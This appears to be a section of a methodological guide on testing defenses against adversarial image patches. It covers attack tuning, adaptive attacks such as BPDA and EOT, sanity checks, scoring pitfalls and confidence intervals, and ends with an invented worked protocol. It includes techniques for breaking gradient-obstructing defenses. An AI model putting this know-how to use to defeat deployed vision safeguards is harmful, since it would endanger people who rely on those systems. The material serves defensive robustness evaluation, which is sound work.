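The main result should be a curve of certified accuracy against patch size, with the defense's settings fixed. For column smoothing, one run is enough, because the top class's vote lead on each image determines the widest patch for which the prediction is certified. For PatchCleanser with an assumed size of 32 pixels, the curve is flat up to 32 and zero from 33 onward. A second curve, with the masks rebuilt for each size, is useful for choosing a setting, but its label should make clear that the defender knew the patch size.

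Shape and number each need their own curves. Strips should appear both upright and sideways, since column smoothing treats them so differently.

The tester has to attack the defense with patches outside the stated set, because the certificate doesn't cover them. For PatchCleanser set to 32 pixels, good choices are squares of 33, 40 and 48 pixels at the uncovered positions, a long rectangle, and a pair of small squares. The tester should also run the same attack with patches just inside the stated set. If it succeeds there on a certified image, the code or the proof contains an error.

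Accuracy under attack inside the certified set is also the right baseline for the generalization gap. If the traffic-sign defense's accuracy under attack fell from 85.7% inside the set to 70% just outside it, the loss would be almost 16 points. Comparing the 70% with the defense's certified accuracy of 60.0% would instead make it look 10 points better on unfamiliar patches.

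## Attacking equally hard in every test condition

An attack success rate can be low because the model resists the patch or because the attack was too weak to find a patch that works. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that researchers can't distinguish these causes with the standard attack suite for whole-image noise. The problem is worse in a test on unseen patches, because developers usually tune an attack on the known patch. If the same settings suit the new patch less well, fewer attacks succeed and the defense seems to generalize.

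### How much steps and restarts matter

Rao and colleagues attacked four of their CIFAR-10 models with patches at random locations and varied the number of optimization steps and restarts. Each restart begins with new colors at a new location. The table gives the robust error in percent.

| Patches in training | 10 steps, 3 restarts | 100 steps, 3 restarts | 500 steps, 3 restarts | 1,000 steps, 3 restarts | 100 steps, 30 restarts | Last two combined |
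|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random colors, random location | 54.7 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Optimized, fixed location | 31.2 | 43.3 | 63.8 | 73.9 | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| Optimized, random location | 16.4 | 18.1 | 37.9 | 57.2 | 33.0 | 60.9 |

The model trained at random locations had an error of 57.2% after 1,000 attack steps, but only 16.8% after 50. The error after 25 steps was almost the same, at 16.7%, so a tester who stopped at 50 would have had good reason to think that the attack had converged. Going from 500 to 1,000 steps added 19 points, so an even longer attack would probably find more failures.

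Tuning the attack on the undefended model would have hidden all this, because that model's error was already 96.9% after 10 steps.

Three runs of 1,000 steps and thirty runs of 100 steps both take 3,000 steps per image, but they don't find the same failures. The long runs did far better against the model trained at random locations, and the short runs did slightly better against the model trained on random colors. Against the model trained at a fixed location, the long and short runs had nearly equal success (73.9% and 71.2%), but counting an image as an error if either attack succeeded gave an error rate of 82.1%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends this scoring, which takes the best attack for each image instead of the attack that is best on average. For a fair comparison, every test condition then needs the same list of attacks, because adding an attack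 can raise the error but not lower it.

### One defense, four different gaps

The generalization gap is the difference between results in two conditions, so attacking one harder than the other can distort it badly. Rao and colleagues trained their fixed-location model only on patches near one corner. The next table gives the model's error at that corner and at random locations, under a weak attack (50 steps, 3 restarts) and under the strong combined attack (33 restarts).

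| Attack at the known corner | Attack at random locations | Error at the corner | Error at random locations | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 12.7 | 35.3 | 22.6 |
| Strong | Strong | 63.4 | 82.1 | 18.7 |
| Strong | Weak | 63.4 | 35.3 | −28.1 |
| Weak | Strong | 12.7 | 82.1 | 69.4 |

If the attack were strong at the corner and weak elsewhere, the model would seem to do better at locations it had never trained on. Equal effort isn't enough if both attacks are weak. The gap in the first row is about right, but the 12.7% error at the corner makes the model look almost immune there.

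Attack effort can also change which defense has the lower error. Under the weak random-location attack, the model trained at random locations had an error of 16.8%, and the model trained with a one-direction location search had 18.4%. Under the strong attack, their errors were 60.9% and 54.2%. With 1,000 images, the first difference could be chance, but the second is much less likely to be.

Against the model trained at random locations, the full location search added 8.9 points to the weak attack but only 2.4 to the strong one. A tester with only the weak results would also have overestimated how much location matters for that model.

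### Fitting the attack to each patch

For every condition, the tester should optimize new content and retune the attack's settings, starting with the step size. Suppose colors run from 0 to 1 and each step changes a value by 0.01. Ten steps can move a value by at most 0.1, and a mid-gray pixel needs 50 steps to become black or white. Larger steps can make the same change in fewer iterations but may overshoot, which could matter more for a small patch, where a few pixels have to be exactly right. As a precaution, trying three or four step sizes on a separate set of images and keeping the one that gives the strongest attack for each patch takes little extra work.

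Penalties also need retuning when the patch size changes. Many attacks on detectors, including those Zheng and colleagues used, add a smoothness penalty based on differences between neighboring pixels. A 25×25 patch has 1,200 pairs of neighbors and a 50×50 patch has 4,900. If the code adds up the differences instead of averaging them, the same penalty weight can penalize the larger patch about four times as much. The larger patch may then do less harm only because the attack forced it to be smoother.

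The number of steps should increase until the result stops changing, but the plateau in Rao and colleagues' results makes robust error a poor signal on its own. A patch can be getting steadily stronger without yet changing any labels. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, therefore measure convergence from the loss, which the attack tries to minimize in their notation. If $\hat L^{(i)}$ is the lowest loss up to step $i$ of a run with $n$ steps, they calculate

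$$D=\frac{\left|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-k)}\right|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)}-\min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

$D$ is the share of the total improvement that came in the last $k$ steps. They set $k$ to 10 and treat an attack as unfinished if $D$ is at least 1%. For long runs, $k$ should be larger. An attack that improves at a constant rate makes 10% of its total improvement in the last 10 of 100 steps, but only 0.5% in the last 10 of 2,000, so it would pass the check while still improving. Setting $k$ to a tenth of the run's steps avoids this.

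If an attack converges after 400 steps with a square patch but needs 2,000 with a strip, both should get 2,000. Effort should be measured in forward and backward passes through the network, as in the attack benchmark in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025). Step counts would leave out the extra passes that a location search makes at each step. When models differ in size, equal pass counts can still mean unequal computation, as *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) documents for language models.

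A tester doesn't have to split the budget evenly among attacks. Scionis and colleagues built combinations of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever one gained the most per pass. Some attacks received only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 passes, because running them longer rarely helped. Their attacks change pixels all over the image, so a tester would have to work out the best split for patches separately.

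All conditions should also use the same attack code, because results can vary between implementations of the same attack. Cinà and colleagues score an attack by how close it comes to the best result from any attack in their benchmark. On this measure, one well-known attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Pintor and colleagues found an error in the four most-used Python attack libraries. Their versions of a standard attack returned the last image they produced, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. A patch attack should save its best result so far.

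### Including the defense in the attack

An adaptive attack has to target the whole defended system, and one failed attempt is weak evidence that a defense is robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Some developers had reused an adaptive attack built for an older defense, and others had optimized a loss that didn't measure whether the attack succeeded. The defenses weren't designed for patches, but the same mistakes can be made when testing patch defenses.

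A hiding attack can easily have the second problem. Suppose a detector draws four boxes around one person, each with a confidence of 0.9. A patch that removes three of them lowers the average confidence to 0.225, but the detector still finds the person. An attack that minimizes the average could end up with such a patch. AdvPatch minimizes the highest confidence in each image instead.

Defenses can also block the gradient, which tells the attacker how to change each pixel. A find-and-erase defense may erase every pixel whose patch probability $p$ is above 0.5. This is a hard switch, and a tiny change in $p$ usually has no effect on it, so the gradient is zero. The usual solution is to run the real defense on the forward pass and replace the switch on the backward pass with a smooth curve such as

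$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(p-0.5)/\tau}}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the curve steeper. The attack can then learn which pixel changes would bring $p$ below the threshold. This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Pintor and colleagues used it on a defense that compresses images as JPEGs. Its accuracy was 74% when they reproduced the original evaluation, with attacks transferred from the undefended model, but about 1% after they approximated the compression and used a stronger attack.

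Randomized defenses need a different fix, because each run gives a different gradient. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs, which is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Using twenty runs per step takes twenty times as much computation, so the pass count should include every run.

Zheng and colleagues report that the defense PAD remained relatively robust in their adaptive tests. They attribute this to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes it difficult to optimize an attack through the gradients. They give a similar explanation for DIFFender, whose diffusion model is random. But both explanations describe obstacles to gradient-based attacks, so they are also reasons to suspect that the attack was too weak. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so an attack that needs a thousand forward passes would take more than eight hours for a single photograph.

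Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), the best AI agent broke 18 of 24 defenses written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in real research code. Agents have become much more capable since then, so asking one to attack the defense is now a reasonable addition to a test. An agent's failure doesn't prove that the defense is robust.

### Adding attacks that don't use the same gradients

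A gradient-free attack needs only the model's output scores, so a blocked gradient can't stop it. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced one for patches, called Patch-RS. It starts with a patch of randomly colored squares, repeatedly changes a block of the patch or moves the whole patch, and keeps each change that improves the attack.

Croce and colleagues compared Patch-RS with Rao and colleagues' gradient attack on undefended ImageNet classifiers. With 20×20 patches and any wrong label counted as a success, Patch-RS succeeded on 79.5% of images against a ResNet, compared with 82.2% for the gradient attack. With 40×40 patches and a chosen target label, Patch-RS was much weaker, at 55.6% compared with 94.8%. Gradients normally give the stronger attack, so if Patch-RS does better on a defended model, the defense is probably obstructing the gradient attack.

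It also helps to include patches transferred from other models, provided that some of those models are defended. Patches made only for undefended models may be very weak. In Croce and colleagues' test of universal 50×50 patches, those transferred from a ResNet produced the target label on VGG for at most 3.3% of images, while Patch-RS patches made directly for VGG did so for 70.8%. By contrast, the printed clothes that Zhang and colleagues optimized partly on two defended detectors also worked against seven other defenses.

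The tests should also use different kinds of attack. *IAP* (2025) presents an attack that makes patches hard to see. It succeeded every time against the Segment and Complete defense, while the best of the other attacks in the comparison succeeded 11.6% of the time. Testing with only the other attacks would have made the defense look strong.

### Checks that reveal a failed attack

A larger patch can reproduce any smaller patch that fits inside it by copying the image's original pixels everywhere else, so if attack success drops as the patch grows, the attack missed a patch that would have worked. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists a similar check, that attack success should rise as the attacker gets more freedom.

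Rao and colleagues' size test fails this check, because the undefended traffic-sign model's error dropped slightly at the 11×11 patch size. The best 11×11 patch can't be weaker than the best smaller one, because every position they allowed for a smaller square lies inside an allowed 11×11 position. The lower error therefore comes from the attack, which used only 50 steps and three restarts. The search may also have done worse because it had fewer positions to choose from.

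The check applies directly to image-specific patches. A universal patch can't copy the original pixels of every image, so a small drop with a larger universal patch may be real.

The undefended model should also do badly in every condition. If it doesn't, the tester should strengthen the attack and, if that fails, report that the condition can't measure the defense. This check is necessary but not sufficient, as the 10-step results showed.

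Attacks at searched locations should succeed at least as often as attacks at random ones with the same number of passes, apart from differences small enough to be chance. An adaptive patch should likewise succeed at least as often as any transfer patch in the same condition.

The tester can check that the attack works by letting the patch cover the entire image. The attacker can then replace the photograph with one from another class, so an attack that still fails is broken. Pintor and colleagues use an equivalent test for whole-image noise.

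#### Planting a patch that the attack should find

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test whether an attack works by running it on a model that is certain to have a weakness. For each test image, they replace only the last layer of the defended network. They train the new layer to give one label to the clean image and slightly altered copies, and another to at least one copy altered as much as the attacker is allowed. They then run the original attack, which should find an image that gets the second label.

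The attacks from eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test. One attack found an adversarial image in only 4% of cases because its code let part of the network change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded every time on the planted weaknesses. Against the real defense, the corrected attack lowered robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

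The test was designed for faint noise, but a tester could adapt it to patches. For each mask, the tester would train the last layer to separate an image with one randomly chosen patch from the clean image and from copies with many other random patches, then check whether the attack finds the planted patch. If the attack finds planted squares but misses planted strips, a low success rate on strips is weak evidence that the defense resists them. If the defense works by finding and erasing patches, the planted patch must be one it fails to erase.

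The test's difficulty needs adjusting, because a test that random guessing can pass is too easy. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore compare each attack with the same number of random attempts. But their test missed one faulty evaluation, in which the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one. When the model had already misclassified an image, this sometimes corrected the mistake.

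### Are worst-case attacks too harsh?

An attacker can't redesign a printed sticker for every camera frame, so image-specific attacks may overstate the physical risk. Rao and colleagues' most robust model, for example, made far fewer errors under a universal patch. Printed patches also weaken with distance. In Zheng and colleagues' photographs, AP50 for people rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine meters. Attackers may not know the defense either. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports both its strongest adaptive attacks and attacks made without that knowledge, which it describes as weaker but more realistic.

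These are good reasons not to read the robust error under image-specific patches as the chance that a sticker will work. But physical attacks can be strong too, as Zhang and colleagues showed with printed clothes. An attacker has to optimize a printed pattern only once, so they can run thousands of optimization steps.

Image-specific attacks are also better for comparing conditions. Rao and colleagues' model did almost as well under the universal patch as on clean images. If every size and shape gave a similar result, the test couldn't show which ones the defense handles worst. A tester should use image-specific attacks to find the weak conditions, then optimize universal patches for those conditions and print them to estimate the physical risk.

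## Scoring and reporting without hiding failures

Attacking every condition equally hard produces a long table of scores, one for each combination of patch size, shape, location rule and number of patches. Most readers will look for a single number, and a badly chosen one can hide a failure that the full table shows.

### Three ways to summarize the conditions

Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model labels image $i$ correctly in condition $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $N$ images and $J$ conditions, there are three common summaries:

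| Summary | Formula | Situation it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over conditions | $\frac{1}{NJ}\sum_i\sum_j c_{ij}$ | Every condition occurs equally often |
| Worst condition | $\min_j\frac1N\sum_i c_{ij}$ | An attacker picks one condition for all images |
| Correct under all conditions | $\frac1N\sum_i\min_j c_{ij}$ | An attacker picks the condition separately for each image |

Suppose a classifier has a robust accuracy of 80% on 100 images in each of three conditions. If the same 20 images fail every time, 80% are correct under all three conditions. If a different 20 images fail in each condition, 60 fail at least once and only 40% are correct under all three. The mean and worst-condition accuracies are 80% in both cases, so reporting only those two figures hides the difference.

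Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined the mean and the all-conditions score (as error rates) for attacks that change the whole image, and argued that the all-conditions score is more natural for security. One of their digit classifiers was 94.6% accurate under small rotations and shifts but 0% accurate under faint noise. Its mean accuracy was 47.3%, although an attacker could always fool it by choosing noise.

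The 40% in the example is an extreme case, because failures often overlap. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model on one kind of noise. It classified 53.4% of images correctly under another kind and 53.1% correctly under both. Testers can't assume such overlap, so they have to measure it by saving the result for every image in every condition.

Even the all-conditions score covers only the conditions in the test. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker could use either noise or a rotation but not both, and 56.0% when the attacker could blend the two. A patch defense that handles long strips in the center and squares at the border may likewise fail on a long strip at the border, so the test should include some combined conditions.

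Ranking defenses by average score instead of worst-case score can also change which one looks best. In *MultiRobustBench*, the three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average. Dai and colleagues also found that longer training generally raised the average score but lowered the worst-case one. A developer who picks a checkpoint by its average score could therefore end up with a model that has weaker worst-case robustness.

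AP50 scores a detector on a whole set of images, so it doesn't directly measure whether the detector finds each person in every condition. The tester can instead fix a confidence threshold and report the share of people the detector finds in every condition, along with the number of false detections.

### What the averages in APDE hide

The main results of Zheng and colleagues include both a mean and a minimum for nine defenses against hiding attacks. The table puts them next to AP50 on images without patches:

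| Defense | Mean AP50 | Minimum AP50 | Clean AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | not given | 92.70 |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| Segment and Complete | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
| Z-Mask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

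The top three defenses have means within 0.6 points of each other, but their minimums differ by almost 15 points. Z-Mask's mean is 26 points higher than that of the undefended detector, yet in its worst case the detector misses nearly everyone.

The overall minimum is the lowest AP50 across 88 combinations, from the eight attacks that Zheng and colleagues ran on all eleven detectors. On YOLOv2 alone, NAPGuard's minimum is 47.48, against TC-EGA, a version of AdvTexture. Eight of the nine overall minimums come from DDETR, and PAD's comes from CenterNet.

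These 88 combinations vary the attack and the detector, but they aren't a planned range of sizes, shapes or locations, so their minimum can be far above the lowest score in the same paper. Segment and Complete has a minimum of 20.62 here but scored 4.17 against AdvCloak, which isn't one of the eight attacks. A paper that reports a "worst case" should list the conditions included in it.

#### Weak attacks raise the mean

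Two of the eight attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, use image generators to make natural-looking patches, which do much less harm. Without a defense, AP50 was 73.48 against GNAP and 71.23 against DM-NAP, compared with 34 to 44 against three stronger attacks. Segment and Complete had its highest AP50, 73.47, against GNAP, where it didn't help. Its mean AP50 is 61.0 over these five attacks but 53.3 over the three stronger ones.

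The undefended mean of 30.74 is also hard to reconcile with these scores. If the scores for these five attacks cover the same detectors as the main table, the mean over all eight attacks would be at least 32.4, even if the other three reduced AP50 to zero. The baseline probably leaves out some of the weaker attacks that the defended means include. With a separate baseline for each of the five attacks, Segment and Complete's average gain falls from 30 points in the main table to 9, and NutNet's falls from 46 to about 25.

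Averaging over detectors can also hide harm. On YOLOv7, NutNet's mean AP50 was 63.66, slightly below the 65.14 without a defense. Part of the reason may be that NutNet erases harmless parts of the picture, since it also lowered YOLOv7's AP50 on clean images from 95.58 to 87.20.

### Locating the patch and protecting the model

NAPGuard located patches best in this benchmark, but NutNet protected the detectors best. Zheng and colleagues scored patch location by applying the overlap formula used for boxes to the pixels of the patch and the marked area.

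Overlap treats a missed patch pixel and a wrongly marked background pixel as equally bad, but they can have different effects. If a patch has 2,500 pixels, a defense that marks 2,000 of them and nothing else has an overlap of 80% but leaves 500 adversarial pixels in the image, which may be enough to fool the model. A defense that marks the whole patch and 5,000 background pixels has an overlap of only 33% but removes the attack.

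The results against TC-EGA fit this explanation. NAPGuard had an overlap of 49% and an AP50 of 68.2, while PAD had an overlap of 21% and an AP50 of 72.8. But erasing too much can also make a defense perform worse. In tests with printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches and did worse than many other defenses. Overlap can help explain a failure, but the main score has to be robust accuracy or AP50 for the objects the system is supposed to find.

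Overlap scores also depend on how the tester averages them. Pooling the pixels of all images gives large patches more weight, whereas averaging one score per image counts every image equally. The defenses located large patches better but protected people less well against them, so pooling gives the most weight to the patches that do the most harm.

### The generalization gap

As a score, the generalization gap compares the known set with a held-out threat at equal attack effort:

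$$\text{gap}=\text{Acc}_{\text{known}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{held-out}}$$

For detectors, AP50 takes the place of accuracy. Both scores should come from the same test images. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, explain why by splitting a similar gap into two parts:

$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)=\underbrace{L_T(f)-L_S(f)}_{\text{new attacks}}+\underbrace{L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)}_{\text{new images}}$$

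Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the expected losses of model $f$ under the known attacks $S$ and a wider set $T$, and $\hat L_S$ is the loss under known attacks on the training images. A developer who compares accuracy on training images with accuracy on held-out patches in new images measures both parts together. Some of that gap is ordinary overfitting to the training photographs, unrelated to the patches.

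As NASMobileNet's small drop on unseen patches showed, a small gap can go with poor accuracy. Consider these invented results, in percent:

| Defense | Known patches | Held-out patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 62 | 23 |
| B | 34 | 32 | 2 |
| None | 30 | 29 | 1 |

Defense B has a much smaller gap than A because it does almost nothing against either kind of patch. A loses 23 points on held-out patches but still protects nearly twice as many images as B. Tramèr and Boneh's undefended digit classifier is a clearer example. It has no gap because its accuracy is 0% under both noise and rotations. A report should give both accuracies beside the gap.

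The gap also mixes the weakness of the defense with the difficulty of the patches. If random squares lower the model's score by 3 points at the known size and 15 at a larger held-out size, about 12 points of the gap could come from the larger squares hiding more of the object. The gap can be negative if a held-out patch is easier than the known ones. A report should therefore give the gap for each held-out condition separately, because in an average a negative gap could cancel out a serious failure.

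### What an attack success rate counts

In the earlier ASR example, a patch broke 36 of the 90 images that a classifier had labeled correctly, and ten more were wrong throughout. Published definitions give three different untargeted ASRs for this one run:

| Definition | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*: newly wrong images, divided by images correct without the patch | 36/90 | 40% |
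| *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), on traffic-sign attacks: newly wrong images, divided by all images | 36/100 | 36% |
| *Vax-a-Net* (2020), on a training-based defense: all wrong images, divided by all images | 46/100 | 46% |

With the second definition, the ASR can't exceed the clean accuracy. A classifier that is right on only half of the clean images can't have an ASR above 50%, so its poor clean accuracy makes it look safer.

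An ASR computed over a subset of the images can make a model look more robust than it is when the subset shrinks. The conditional ASR of Liang and colleagues leaves out people whom a gray patch already hides. For the vision-language model InternVL3-2B, it fell from 57.7% on familiar datasets to 35.4% on new street scenes, although the model found the person in only 27.6% of the new images even without a patch. Just 305 of the 999 new images passed the gray-patch test, and the model still found the person under the adversarial patch in about 197 of them, or 20% of the whole set. Reports should therefore accompany a conditional rate with the number of images in its denominator and the accuracy over all images.

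Reports on defenses that raise an alarm need to give the false-alarm rate alongside the attack success rate (ASR). *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* (2020) counts an attack as successful only if it fools the classifier and also avoids detection. This definition is reasonable, but a defense could reach an ASR of 0% under it by flagging every image. The paper limits false alarms to 5%.

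For detectors, the rule for counting a box as correct matters as much as the denominator. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* describes patches that split one good box into several smaller ones, none of which overlaps the object by 0.5. AP50 then counts the object as missed, even though the detector reported boxes there. When Liang and colleagues raised the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.9, the conditional ASR of another model, Qwen3-VL-2B, rose from 20.1% to 95.6% with the same patch. Such results are easier to interpret when missing boxes and misplaced boxes are reported separately.

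Reports also need to state whether a higher or lower score is better. For appearing attacks, *DisPatch* (2025) calculates average precision with the patch treated as the real object, so a lower value is better, whereas a higher value is better for hiding attacks.

### Controls for every condition

Every results table should include clean accuracy, because a defense that stops patches may also lower accuracy on ordinary images. An average over classes can hide a drop in a single class. *Vax-a-Net* notes that a defense could score well against targeted patches by never predicting the attacker's class. If the target is "toaster", the tester should check that the defended model still recognizes real toasters.

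Each condition also needs a result for the undefended model under an attack optimized against that model. APDE's averages show that a single baseline for the whole table isn't enough, and its shape comparison has no undefended row.

A row for random-texture patches in the results table shows how much of the damage comes from covering the object. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) placed patches on airplanes in aerial photographs and tested an undefended YOLOv2 detector. They scored the detector against its own output on the unpatched photographs, so its average precision without a patch was 100%.

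| Patch side, relative to the airplane's box | Random texture | Optimized patch | Extra loss from the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52.3 | 5.6 | 46.7 |
| 0.1 | 94.0 | 37.8 | 56.2 |

The larger patch lowered the detector's precision more overall, but random noise of the same size caused half of that drop. The pattern itself lowered precision more at the smaller size, although there was also more precision left to lose. Without the random-texture column, a reader would attribute nearly all of the large patch's effect to the optimization.

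### Images, seeds and confidence intervals

When robust accuracy is near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 percentage points with 100 test images and ±3 with 1,000. These intervals overstate the uncertainty when comparing two conditions on the same images, because an image that is hard in one condition is often hard in the other.

Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two results on image $i$, which is 1, 0 or −1 for a classifier. The standard error of the mean difference $\bar d$ over $n$ images is

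$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on language models, recommends this paired calculation as a "free" reduction in uncertainty. Suppose a defense gets 800 of 1,000 images right with known patches and 700 of the same 1,000 right with held-out patches. With the held-out patches, it gets 120 images wrong that it previously got right, and 20 right that it previously got wrong. The 95% interval for the 10-point gap is 7.8 to 12.2 points when the results are paired by image, compared with 6.2 to 13.8 when they are treated as unrelated.

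Pairing works best when only the tested property changes. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) fixes the random seed for patch placement, so images in different tests differ only in the patch's content. A test of shape should similarly keep the same patch centers wherever the masks fit.

AP50 isn't an average over images, so the formula doesn't apply to it. The tester can use a bootstrap instead, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test set. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on matching images with text, describes a version that also suits patch tests:

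1. Draw as many images as the test set contains, at random and with replacement.
2. Keep each image's results from all conditions together, including every object in it.
3. Recompute the complete score for each condition, and then the difference.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

The tester should resample whole images, because several people in one photograph aren't independent tests. For video, the tester should resample whole clips, since neighboring frames are nearly identical.

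With few images, an exact binomial interval is safer than the usual normal approximation or the bootstrap. Liang and colleagues report a conditional ASR of 100% for InternVL3-2B on a set of 41 images. The normal approximation and the bootstrap would both give an interval from 100% to 100%, while an exact binomial interval for 40 successes in 40 attempts runs from 91% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

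The worst condition's measured accuracy tends to be too low, because a condition can score worst partly by chance. If a defense's true accuracy were 70% in each of 20 conditions, and each condition were tested on a different set of 100 images, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 61%. Using the same images in every condition reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Rerunning the worst condition on fresh images gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

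None of these intervals covers random variation from training a model or optimizing a patch, so each condition needs several patches from different random seeds. The main score should allow for an attacker choosing the strongest patch. The report should also give the result of every training run, since a developer shouldn't select a run by its final test score. *SNAP-UQ* (2025) calculates a separate interval for each seed, because treating results from different seeds as extra images can make the interval too narrow.

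### Signs of a misleading score

A reader can often spot these problems without rerunning the test:

| Misleading practice | Sign in the paper |
|---|---|
| Averaging away a failure | One overall score, with no results for individual conditions |
| Adding weak attacks to the average | The undefended model does well in some of the averaged conditions |
| Calling a narrow minimum the worst case | No list of the sizes, shapes, locations and attacks it covers |
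| Using patch localization as the main result | High overlap scores, but no accuracy or AP50 under attack |
| Presenting a small gap as robustness | The gap appears without the two scores behind it |
| Attacking held-out patches less hard | Fewer steps, or only transfer patches, in the new conditions |
| Choosing a flattering denominator | The ASR has no stated denominator or number of images |
| Reporting only targeted success | No robust accuracy, which hid large losses on ImageNet-Patch |
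| Ignoring the cost of the defense | No clean accuracy or false-alarm rate |
| Crediting the defense for an easy condition | No undefended result for that condition |
| Mistaking occlusion for an attack | No random or gray patch of the same size and shape |
| Treating chance as progress | A gain of a few points from one patch or training run, with no interval for the difference |

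## A complete test protocol, worked through for one defense

Suppose a developer has trained an ImageNet classifier to resist patches by adding one adversarial 50×50 square at a random location in each 224×224 training image. The developer wants to know how the classifier handles other patches. The defense and all its results below are invented, but the amount of computation needed follows from the design of the test.

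The protocol has eight steps:

1. Write down the known set and freeze the defense.
2. Choose the held-out conditions, using gray patches to rule out sizes that mostly hide the object.
3. Screen the defense with ready-made transfer patches.
4. Tune the attack for each mask on separate images, and check that it works.
5. Attack the defense while changing one property of the patch at a time.
6. Attack it with randomly drawn combinations of properties.
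7. Attack the worst conditions much harder on new images, together with the known patch.
8. Publish the score and the controls for every condition.

### The known set and the held-out conditions

The developer optimized a separate patch for each training image and let the patch's pixels take any value. The developer also chose among saved versions of the classifier by comparing their accuracy on ImageNet-Patch, so the ten patches in that dataset also count as known.

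| Property | Known | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50×50 pixels (5% of the image) | 25×25 (1.25%), 71×71 (10%), 100×100 (20%) |
| Shape | Square | 1:4 rectangle, disc, eyeglass-like frame |
| Number | One | Two or four patches with the same total area |
| Location | All 30,625 positions | None |
| Texture | Training patches, ImageNet-Patch | New patches from the final attack |

Because training covered every position, tests at the border or with a location search only look for weak spots inside the known set.

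The tester sets the upper size limit by measuring how much a gray square lowers the undefended classifier's accuracy. In this invented example, a 100×100 square lowers it from 78% to 67%, a relative loss of 14%, which is within the 20% limit that the tester set in advance. A 141×141 square lowers it to 51%, a relative loss of 35%, so the tester stops at 100×100.

The tester draws the random combinations for step 6 only after the developer has frozen the defense. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest that followed the same order. Teams built defenses to stop a language model from revealing a secret, and the attacks began after that phase ended. The organizers also tested each defense on ordinary requests, because a model can protect the secret by refusing every request. Clean accuracy serves the same purpose for a classifier.

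### What the full grid costs

Four sizes, four shapes, three location rules (random, border and searched) and three numbers of patches make 144 conditions. With 1,000 images, 100 optimization steps and 10 restarts, the number of attack steps is

$$144\times1{,}000\times100\times10=144\text{ million}$$

Each step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, and a location search adds more passes. A few conditions are impractical. For example, four frames at the smallest size would have rings only 2.5 pixels thick.

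The attack in this grid is also fairly weak. Zhou and colleagues tested their certified defense with 80 random starts of 150 steps on each of 500 images, or 6 million steps per condition, but they used only two sizes of square patch. Running the full grid with that many steps per condition would take 864 million steps.

How long this takes depends on the defense. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers that resist small perturbations, reports that its standard attack took 1.6 hours on one GPU for a small ImageNet classifier. Running 144 tests of that length would take about 230 hours. At the speed of PAD, which needs about 30 seconds per image, 144 million forward passes would take about 137 years.

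### A smaller test

The tester can start from the known condition and change one property at a time. That requires 11 conditions: the known one, three other sizes, three other shapes, two other location rules and two other patch counts. The table shows this reduced test.

| Part of the test | Conditions | Images | Steps per image | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made patches, with and without the defense | 1 | 5,000 | 20 forward passes | 0.1 |
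| One property at a time | 11 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11.0 |
| Random combinations | 12 | 300 | 1,000 | 3.6 |
| Attacks on the undefended model | 23 | 300 | 300 | 2.1 |
| Full attack | 5 | 500 new ones | 10,000 | 25.0 |
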